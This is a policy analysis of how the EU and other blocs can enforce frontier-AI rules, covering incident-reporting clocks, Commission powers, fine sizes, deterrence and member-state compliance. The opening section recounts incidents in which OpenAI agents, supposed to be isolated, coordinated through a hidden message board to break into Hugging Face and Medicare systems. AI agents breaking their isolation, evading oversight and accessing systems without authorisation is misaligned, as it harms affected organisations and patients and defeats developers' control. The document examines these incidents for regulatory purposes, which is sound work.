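The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate through a message board, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. ITPro reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

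The other case began earlier and took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agents gained access.

The table applies each time limit to both cases. Because the Medicare discovery could fall on any day in August, the table gives the earliest and latest possible deadlines for that case.

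| Clock | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September |
| EU Code, breach of fundamental rights law, 15 days | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September |

These dates assume that each rule covers the incident, which is doubtful in several cases. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. In California, neither break-in appears to have caused an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents had deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way. The secret message board might be evidence of such deception in the Hugging Face break-in. In the EU, it is still disputed whether the AI Act covers models under test. Even if it does, the five-day reporting period for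 the Hugging Face break-in ended on 25 July, before the Commission could impose fines.

The start of each reporting deadline would also have depended on the rule's wording. On 20 July, OpenAI thought its agents were the likely attackers. The Code's five-day deadline would have started then, because a developer only has to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach. In New York, OpenAI could have argued that the deadline had not started because it was still investigating and had made no determination.

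In the Medicare case, whether the notice on 10 September met the Code's deadline depends partly on how officials classify the event. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, the notice came at least five days after the latest deadline. If it was only a violation of patients' privacy rights, the notice was in time provided OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. This comparison treats Australia as the recipient, but the Code requires a report to the AI Office, and a developer could meet that duty in full without telling Australia anything.

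### What a common channel could have changed

EU commissioner Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that these covered the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU.

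Her remarks do not explain why the press was sometimes faster. A developer may not have known about an incident, may have thought it fell outside the definition, or may have broken its duty to report. A common channel with a wider definition would deal with the second possibility and make the third easier to prove, but it would not help when the developer has not noticed the incident.

Incident reporting would probably have helped Hugging Face only a little. No reporting rule could have stopped a three-day attack that OpenAI had not detected. A channel open to victims would have let Hugging Face send technical details to the authority before its public statement on 16 July, and the authority could have asked every frontier developer to check its logs. That might have saved a few days in finding the source. However, OpenAI could read about the break-in after 16 July, and it still needed four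 more days.

Faster reporting could have made more of a difference in the Medicare case. Of the 84 days, 44 to 74 passed before OpenAI knew anything, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that period. OpenAI then took the remaining 10 to 40 days to notify the government. With a 24-hour alert, Australia would have known 9 to 39 days sooner, but only if the alert channel included Australia, which an EU channel would not have done automatically. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) lists Australia among the signatories of the autumn's joint statement on frontier AI, so a channel built around that group could have reached it directly.

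Reducing the longest delay would require better detection. A bloc could require developers to record every outside system their agents contact, keep those records for a fixed period and search them whenever an alert arrives. Such searches can work. After news of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own agents' activity and found comparable incidents, according to Mondaq. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but an agreement could require every developer that receives an alert to complete the same search within ten days and report the result, even if it finds nothing.

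## Enforcement against developers

*Article 88* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach may ask the Commission to use those powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as an advantage over EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.

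### The EU's ladder of powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred first step. The Office reserves the formal powers, which range from requesting documents to imposing fines, for cases where dialogue is not enough.

| Step | Trigger | Developer's rights | Route to court |
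|---|---|---|---|
| Information request, Article 91 | The Commission needs information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel makes a substantiated request | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a warning about fines | Challenge the request if it is binding, or a later fine for not answering |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Stated reasons; a chance to object to an outside expert | Challenge the decision demanding access |
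| Order to comply or reduce risk, Article 93 | The order is "necessary and appropriate"; for risk reduction, an evaluation must also have raised serious and substantiated concern | A hearing, unless the case is urgent; a chance to offer commitments | Challenge the order |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | As for other orders | Challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it |
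| Fine, Article 101 | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to cooperate at an earlier step | Preliminary findings, time to reply and access to the file | Ask the court to cancel or reduce the fine, at the risk of an increase |

A developer can challenge a binding Commission decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before taking it.

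Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets a developer's lawyers answer an information request, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission set a minimum speed and capacity for the access it demands, so a developer cannot obstruct the tests by, for example, limiting evaluators to one question a minute.

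Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from developers, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so in practice these requests work as orders. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can demand risk reduction only after it has evaluated the model and found serious cause for concern. It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model.

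A restriction might limit a model to certain customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes the model away from customers who already have it. A developer can try to avoid these measures by offering commitments, such as adding a safeguard by a certain date. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way.

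The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also lets the Commission keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission can do this on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a power to stop a release, but developers could challenge its legal basis. The Commission wrote the regulation under two articles that authorise it to set detailed procedures, and a developer could argue that a sales ban is more than a procedure. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on this.

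Imposing a fine takes longer. The developer may submit up to 50 pages in reply to the preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's evidence without redactions, but its own employees get a version with other companies' secrets removed. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

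### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. He was well placed to know, because his firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman said requests had already gone to more than 30 companies.

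On the wording of the Act, developers had to answer the requests, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, which governs models and has no voluntary version, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Mätzler and Mondaq both treat the requests as formal. The title was a poor choice because it suggests that answering was optional, as it is for the simple requests that the Omnibus introduced for certain AI systems, and a developer that ignored the request could cite the title in its defence.

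According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The other set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked how these developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. The Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

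OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By the time Virkkunen spoke in Lisbon in November, the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies, ECO reports.

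The Commission's further questions to the two companies in early November covered the number and location of incidents. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

At the start of December 2026, enforcement still appeared to be at its first stage. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings, corrective orders or fines against a developer of general-purpose models. Some news reports called its questions an investigation, but Virkkunen said that requests for information usually come first and that an investigation could follow.

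Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to go further. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the EU's Digital Services Act beginning to apply to large online platforms in August 2023, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team behind those cases was also larger and had experience from competition law.

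### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent cap therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Developer | Annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75 percent |
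| Medium-sized developer | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 percent |
| Large AI company | €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3 percent |
| Technology group | €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3 percent |

The last row represents a company roughly the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, for which Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. This assumes that the Commission can count the whole group's turnover. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a group that develops its models in a subsidiary might contest the calculation.

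The start-up could in theory be fined three-quarters of a year's turnover. For other breaches of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small company is the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 contains no such rule. It does require the Commission to act proportionately and consider commitments under the Code of Practice, so a fine of that size is unlikely except for a serious breach.

The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks a safety duty, gives misleading information, denies access to a model or ignores an order. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but the text of Article 101 does not support this. A lower maximum would be a mistake in any case, because a developer with a serious breach to hide could save money by refusing to cooperate.

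Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover triples in a year, a maximum of 3 percent of the preceding year's turnover is 1 percent of its current turnover.

### When a fine deters

Economists usually treat a fine as a cost that a company weighs against the gain from breaking the law. A fine deters a company that thinks this way if:

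chance of detection and punishment × fine > gain from the breach

The chance that a breach leads to a fine that survives in court is smaller than the chance that somebody notices the breach. Suppose the regulator discovers half of all breaches, fines the developer in half of those cases and wins 80 percent of the court cases that follow. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent. Regulators can lose in court even after long cases. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022.

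The table applies the formula to the large AI company with a turnover of €10 billion, assuming it always receives the maximum fine of €300 million. It also shows the effect of adding a one-year ban on EU sales, which would cost the company €1 billion in lost profit.

| Breach | Gain | Expected fine | Expected cost of fine and ban | What deters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping an outside evaluation | €10 million | €60 million | €260 million | The fine |
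| Releasing a model two months early, without the required tests | €200 million | €60 million | €260 million | Only the fine and ban together |
| Releasing an unsafe model that wins a lasting lead over rivals | €2 billion | €60 million | €260 million | Neither |

A fine alone would deter the early release only if the chance of punishment exceeded two-thirds (€200 million divided by €300 million). No fine within the legal maximum can deter the breach in the last row, because the developer would still gain €1.7 billion even if punishment were certain. With the ban added, it would still gain €700 million. To prevent that gain, the regulator has to keep the model off the market before the developer has won its lead. This is the main reason for a bloc to have an interim power like the one in the implementing regulation, but with a clearer legal basis.

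A ban also makes sense when the developer cannot pay a large fine. A start-up with €2 million in the bank can lose at most €2 million, however large the fine, and its investors may accept that risk for a product that could be worth billions. A fine also doesn't take a dangerous model off the market.

However, a ban deters developers only if they believe the Commission would impose it. Hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on the model would lose access immediately, so officials will hesitate. If the Commission imposed the ban in only half the cases in which it fined the developer, the expected cost of releasing early would fall from €260 million to €160 million, and releasing early would again be profitable. The Commission could make a ban more believable by starting with narrower restrictions, such as stopping new sales or disabling one dangerous function, and by giving existing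 customers time to move to another model. A ban is also a weaker deterrent if the developer is willing to leave the market.

Compensation claims could add to the expected cost of a breach, but the EU has shelved its plan for AI liability rules. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament consider this a gap in the law. Common liability rules would make it easier for a company to sue a developer whose model had broken into its systems, whether or not the Commission took up the case.

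The formula assumes that a developer decides rationally and knows the odds. Some breaches come from carelessness or confusion about what the law requires, and for those an early warning from the AI Office may be more effective than a larger fine. Bad publicity also matters to a company that sells to banks and governments, though its effect is hard to quantify.

### Reaching a developer with no office in the bloc

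A developer in California or Hangzhou can sell to Europeans through a website. The Commission's powers cover that developer too, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, but collecting a fine from it is harder. National courts in the EU will enforce a Commission fine against bank accounts and other assets on their territory, but American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. A company with no European assets could therefore refuse to pay.

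According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, the Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it puts a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

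The AI Office can thus write to a foreign developer's representative in Europe, but it can't collect a fine from the representative, because Article 101 provides for fines only on developers. The representative can also be a small firm with hardly any assets. Another bloc could require a foreign developer to deposit money or buy a guarantee from a local bank. For the large AI company above, a guarantee for the full €300 million might cost a few million a year, which it could easily afford. A start-up might not find a bank willing to provide one, so the amount should depend on turnover.

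A bloc can also act through companies that sell access to a developer's models. Many businesses buy this access from large cloud services, which have subsidiaries and data centres in Europe. But Articles 91 to 93 are addressed to the model's developer, so they do not let the Commission order a separate cloud company to stop supplying a model that the developer refuses to withdraw. An agreement should state that an order to withdraw a model also binds cloud services as soon as the regulator notifies them.

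Authorities can use app stores to limit ordinary users' access to an AI product. EU product law already lets them require online services to restrict access to a product that poses a serious risk, if no other measure works. This law covers AI systems such as a chatbot app, but not the underlying model. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner took a different route and reported the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it. A direct legal duty on app stores would be faster and more predictable.

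Business customers may give regulators the most leverage over developers, because most of them have offices in the bloc and a reputation to protect. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also lets companies that build on a model report its developer for breaching the Act. These companies will often notice missing documentation before the AI Office does, although a company that depends on one supplier may be reluctant to report that supplier.

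These measures can cut off most of a developer's European income without anyone collecting a fine abroad. They will not stop a determined individual who connects through another country or runs an open-weight copy at home. For some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, a few such users may be enough to cause harm.

### Checking what developers declare

Even a well-designed penalty works only if the regulator finds out about the breach, and much of what the AI Office knows comes from developers. They calculate their own training compute, judge whether a model is similar to a safer one, run most of the tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

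In November 2026, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this objection in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its information requests with every power it has, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

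Computing power is probably the easier of the two to check. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Its cloud bills show that it rented 20,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Large training runs often use around 40 percent of the chips' capacity, which gives:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

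This is more than four times the declared figure. Even at 10 percent of capacity, the total would slightly exceed the threshold. The chips may have done other work, such as answering customers' questions, so the bills do not prove that the declaration was false. But they would justify a demand for the training logs. However, Article 91 lets the Commission question only model developers. A bloc should be able to ask cloud companies and chip suppliers the same questions.

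An authority can check a developer's test results by repeating a random sample of them. If five of 100 results are false and the authority repeats 20, it has a 68 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. This assumes that a repeated test reliably exposes a false result, which is optimistic given how much scores vary with the test settings.

Detecting more breaches does not make up for a reluctance to fine developers. In the deterrence example, raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 68 percent raises the expected fine from €60 million to about €82 million, still well short of the €200 million that the developer gains by releasing early. If the authority discovered every breach but still fined in only half the cases and lost a fifth of those in court, the expected fine would be €120 million.

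The AI Office's powers to gather evidence on site are also limited. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can interview company staff, but according to Mondaq, the powers to interview people and inspect premises apply to AI systems within the AI Office's exclusive competence, not to models as such. The AI Office could probably use these powers against a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model, but only to investigate the chatbot. Its inspectors could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco without American consent. The whistleblower tool that the AI Office launched in the summer may partly compensate for these limits, if employees abroad are willing to use it.

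The AI Office, which would do the checking, had about 125 staff in October 2026, The New Indian Express reports, and only some of them supervise frontier models. AP reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The European Parliament's Brando Benifei considers current staffing far too low for the risks. The Office can also call on the scientific panel's 60 members and its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outside advisers can help design tests or interpret results, but they cannot replace full-time investigators.

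More staff would not let the AI Office test a model that a foreign government forbids the developer to share. The Office can refuse to accept the developer's claims about such a model and keep it off the market, but it cannot verify those claims. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US imposed export controls, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again.

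Authorities in other fields also rely on declarations. European manufacturers certify many of their own products, and taxpayers fill in their own returns. Such systems work when the authority checks enough declarations to make lying risky. Weak checks allowed Volkswagen to sell diesel cars programmed to recognise a laboratory test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. The deception came to light only after American researchers measured the exhaust on the road. In 2018 the EU passed a law that lets the Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. With frontier models, a bloc could start with the cheapest checks, comparing declared compute with cloud bills and repeating a random sample of tests. It could then assign its few specialists to the models where those checks reveal discrepancies.

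## How member states are held to the agreement

A regulator can penalise developers only if governments give it the legal powers, staff and independence to do so. A government that signs an agreement on frontier AI can weaken the agreement at home in at least four ways, often without openly breaking it.

A member state can pass the necessary national law late. Under a treaty, its developers have no duties until the law passes. One state's delay can also affect the others. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in every member state, partly because some governments had not set up their authorities. A government can also pass the law on time but give its authority too little money to test anything.

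A member government can treat a local company leniently. In November 2023 France and Germany, home to the developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. A government that takes this view in negotiations may still hold it when it has to enforce the rules. A government can also stretch the security exemption by calling a commercial model a defence project, and then refuse to show other members the evidence because it is secret.

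A host state is tempted to enforce leniently because it keeps most of the gain and suffers only part of the harm. Suppose strict enforcement costs the state €100 million a year in lost taxes and investment and prevents €500 million a year in expected harm, spread evenly over ten members. The bloc gains a net €400 million a year, but the host state avoids only €50 million of harm, so it loses €50 million a year by enforcing the rules.

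### Central and national enforcement

EU data protection law is an example of common rules enforced by the host state. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads any cross-border case. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the technology industry. Authorities in other countries can object to its draft decisions. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute by vote.

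| Case | Start | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | €30–50 million | €225 million | 2 years 9 months |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | €28–36 million | €210 million | 4 years 7 months |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US | August 2020 | None | €1.2 billion | 2 years 9 months |

The Board's published decisions include the draft fines, and in the first two cases the final fine was four to six times the highest amount the Irish authority had proposed. These cases are not representative, since most Irish drafts went through without a vote. They also don't prove that Ireland was protecting its technology sector, because its officials may have read the law more narrowly. But if the bloc had relied on the host state alone, the draft fines would have stood.

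The Board could correct the amounts but not the delays. It was 2025 before the EU adopted a regulation that limits most cross-border investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases.

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules. However, if the Commission is slow or gives in to pressure from a foreign government, no national authority can take over the case. A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but judges will not run the investigation themselves.

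EU banking supervision offers a compromise between central and national enforcement. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly and leaves smaller ones to national authorities, but it can take over supervision of any smaller bank if it thinks the national authority is supervising it poorly. A bloc without a strong central regulator could let the host state lead each case and have a joint body take over if the state misses a deadline. The joint body would need its own investigators to make the threat of a takeover credible.

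### Tools against a state

Peer review is the mildest tool. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works in finance and aviation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering, uses 11 defined outcomes to check whether a country's authorities carry out the rules it has adopted. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which can make banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. According to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026), Monaco is working to get off the grey list. In October 2026 it signed a new protocol on confiscating criminal assets. The listing may have encouraged Monaco to sign, but seven other Council of Europe members signed the same day.

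Reviewers can also help a government that wants to comply but lacks the means. After the UN's civil aviation agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Similar help would do more good than a fine for an AI authority with three employees and no computing budget.

A non-compliance committee goes further by agreeing a plan with the state. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss its deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. On the advice of the protocol's committee, the other parties called for limits on Russia's exports of these chemicals and linked international funding to its progress. Russia stopped making the main ones at the end of 2000. The method worked because Russia admitted the problem and wanted the money. It would be weaker against a government that denied favouring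 its national champion.

Arbitration suits a narrow dispute between two governments, such as whether one wrongly rejected the other's test reports. It is less useful when a lax authority puts every member at slight risk, because no single government has much reason to pay for the case. Even in the EU, where any member state can sue another, only about half a dozen such cases have reached judgment.

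The EU relies mainly on the Commission to hold member states to its rules. In an infringement procedure, the Commission writes to the government, then sets out its legal case in a "reasoned opinion", and finally takes the state to the Court of Justice. The first judgment normally only declares the breach. If the state ignores it, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a lump sum, daily payments or both. Directives, which each state must write into its own law, are an exception: the Court can order payments in the first judgment if the government has not notified the Commission of that law. The AI Act is a regulation, so this exception does not cover a state that fails to set up its AI authority.

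The full procedure can take many years. The Commission first wrote to Hungary about its asylum rules in December 2015. The Court found a breach in December 2020, and in June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance. The lenient state in the earlier example, gaining €50 million a year, would have made about €425 million over those eight and a half years, more than twice the lump sum. The daily payments would make further leniency unprofitable, but the AI models in question would be long out of date by then.

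Courts can act faster through interim orders. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland at the EU's Court of Justice over a coal mine near their border. In May the Court ordered Poland to stop mining there, and in September it added a penalty of €500,000 a day. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted about €68 million from its EU funds. An agreement on frontier AI should allow similar interim orders, since a dangerous model can cause harm within weeks.

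The EU can also suspend a state's voting rights, but only for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's basic values, and only if all the other governments agree that the breach exists. No member state has lost its vote this way. Withholding money has been easier because it takes a qualified majority of governments rather than all of them. In December 2022 the governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds over weaknesses in its protection of the EU budget.

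Few other blocs have a large budget from which to deduct a penalty. They could instead stop recognising a lax state's test reports, so that its developers would need approval from another member. This would put pressure on the government through the companies it was protecting and shield the other members from bad tests. Cutting the state off from incident alerts would be a mistake, because attackers could then use its hospitals and networks to reach the rest of the bloc.

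### The Council of Europe convention

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius relies on much gentler methods. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles include transparency, oversight and accountability. Parties should adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. The convention sets no compute threshold, release procedure or deadline for reporting incidents.

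The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration at any time. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, which the EU will do through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. A government could therefore join without imposing any specific duty on its frontier developers.

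Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. National defence is outside its scope. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that accidentally reads patients' records during a test interferes with their privacy, so the convention may cover this more clearly than the AI Act does, though it would put the duty on the state rather than the developer.

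Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how negotiators lowered protection between drafts, partly by regulating private companies only indirectly. An earlier study for the Council of Europe had presented a framework convention as one option, noting that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might hold back innovation, and that states would be more willing to join a framework. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties need not be weak, since the parties must read them alongside human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, so a person harmed by an AI system might eventually benefit from the AI convention there. This would not help against Canada, Japan or the United States, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

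The follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, made up of official representatives. It reviews how the parties carry out the convention, but it can't impose fines.

| | EU infringement procedure | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a breach | The Commission or another member state | Another party |
| Who decides | The Court of Justice | The parties, by negotiation or other peaceful means |
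| Penalty | Lump sum, daily payments or both | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Not yet in force |

The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, and no other ratification appears to have followed by December. The convention therefore still needs four more ratifications to enter into force. At least three must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. A Council of Europe leaflet nevertheless describes "a global framework in place".

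### Neighbours who inspect each other

Nuclear inspection is the clearest example of states letting outsiders check their most sensitive facilities. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, Commission inspectors can visit civil nuclear sites throughout the EU and examine their records. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, withdraw financial or technical help, place it under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. The Commission put a German fuel company under administration in 1990. The checks do not cover material for defence needs.

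Brazil and Argentina, which had competing nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency called ABACC in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects both. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it. Each government therefore has experts who know what to look for, and each has something to lose if the arrangement collapses.

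Inspectors in both systems compare a plant's records with what they can measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 35 and has 97 left, then 8 kilograms are missing, an amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. But if somebody copies a model's parameters, the original file stays where it was, so the same calculation would find nothing missing. Inspectors can count AI chips, so a bloc could use this method to check data centres, but it would not show what the chips had produced.

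Inspectors can measure uranium without learning how a plant enriches it. Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and inspectors checked the material going in and out. Testing whether an AI model has a hidden dangerous ability may require much deeper access, which could reveal the developer's methods.

Under ABACC, Brazil and Argentina each had nuclear plants for the other to inspect, whereas most members of an AI bloc have no frontier developer. If Portuguese experts inspected a French laboratory, France would have nothing comparable to inspect in Portugal, so it would have less reason to accept the visits. Euratom's common inspectorate is therefore a better model than ABACC for a bloc with only one or two strong AI industries.

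### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted agreed minimum standards and was able to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. In one version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would need to act together to avoid it.

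The standards could require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The report's example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. National regulators would inspect their own companies, to keep the most valuable technical secrets from international staff. The organisation could also monitor companies for governments that lacked the expertise, which would help where authorities are underfunded.

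In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country does not meet international standards for overseeing them. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely than others to achieve their aims. The trade component may not explain the difference, since governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties that they already intend to keep.

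The proposal mainly assumes that leading AI states are already regulating the technology and will apply the common standards at home. In 2023 it predicted that national systems combining liability with licensing, or something close to it, would probably emerge in the coming years. By December 2026 this had not happened in the United States, where testing for the federal government was voluntary and the laws of California and New York required no licence. Even the EU has no licensing and has shelved its plan for AI liability rules.

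An honest certifier would therefore have to refuse the United States, and the certified countries would have to exclude products built on most of the leading models. They would probably lower the standard until the United States passed. The paper warns that if a key state left the stricter version, others might follow, and the system could fall back to a weaker form or collapse.

Certification looks more practical inside a bloc. A joint body could certify each member's AI authority, and the other member states would recognize that authority's approvals only while its certificate was valid. This would need no cooperation from the United States or China, and it would give each government a direct reason to fund its authority properly.

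### Leaving the agreement

A state can also leave an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit rules of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the state itself usually judges whether this has happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. Under the Paris climate agreement, a party needs no such reason, but it can't give notice during the first three years and must wait a year after giving notice before it can leave.

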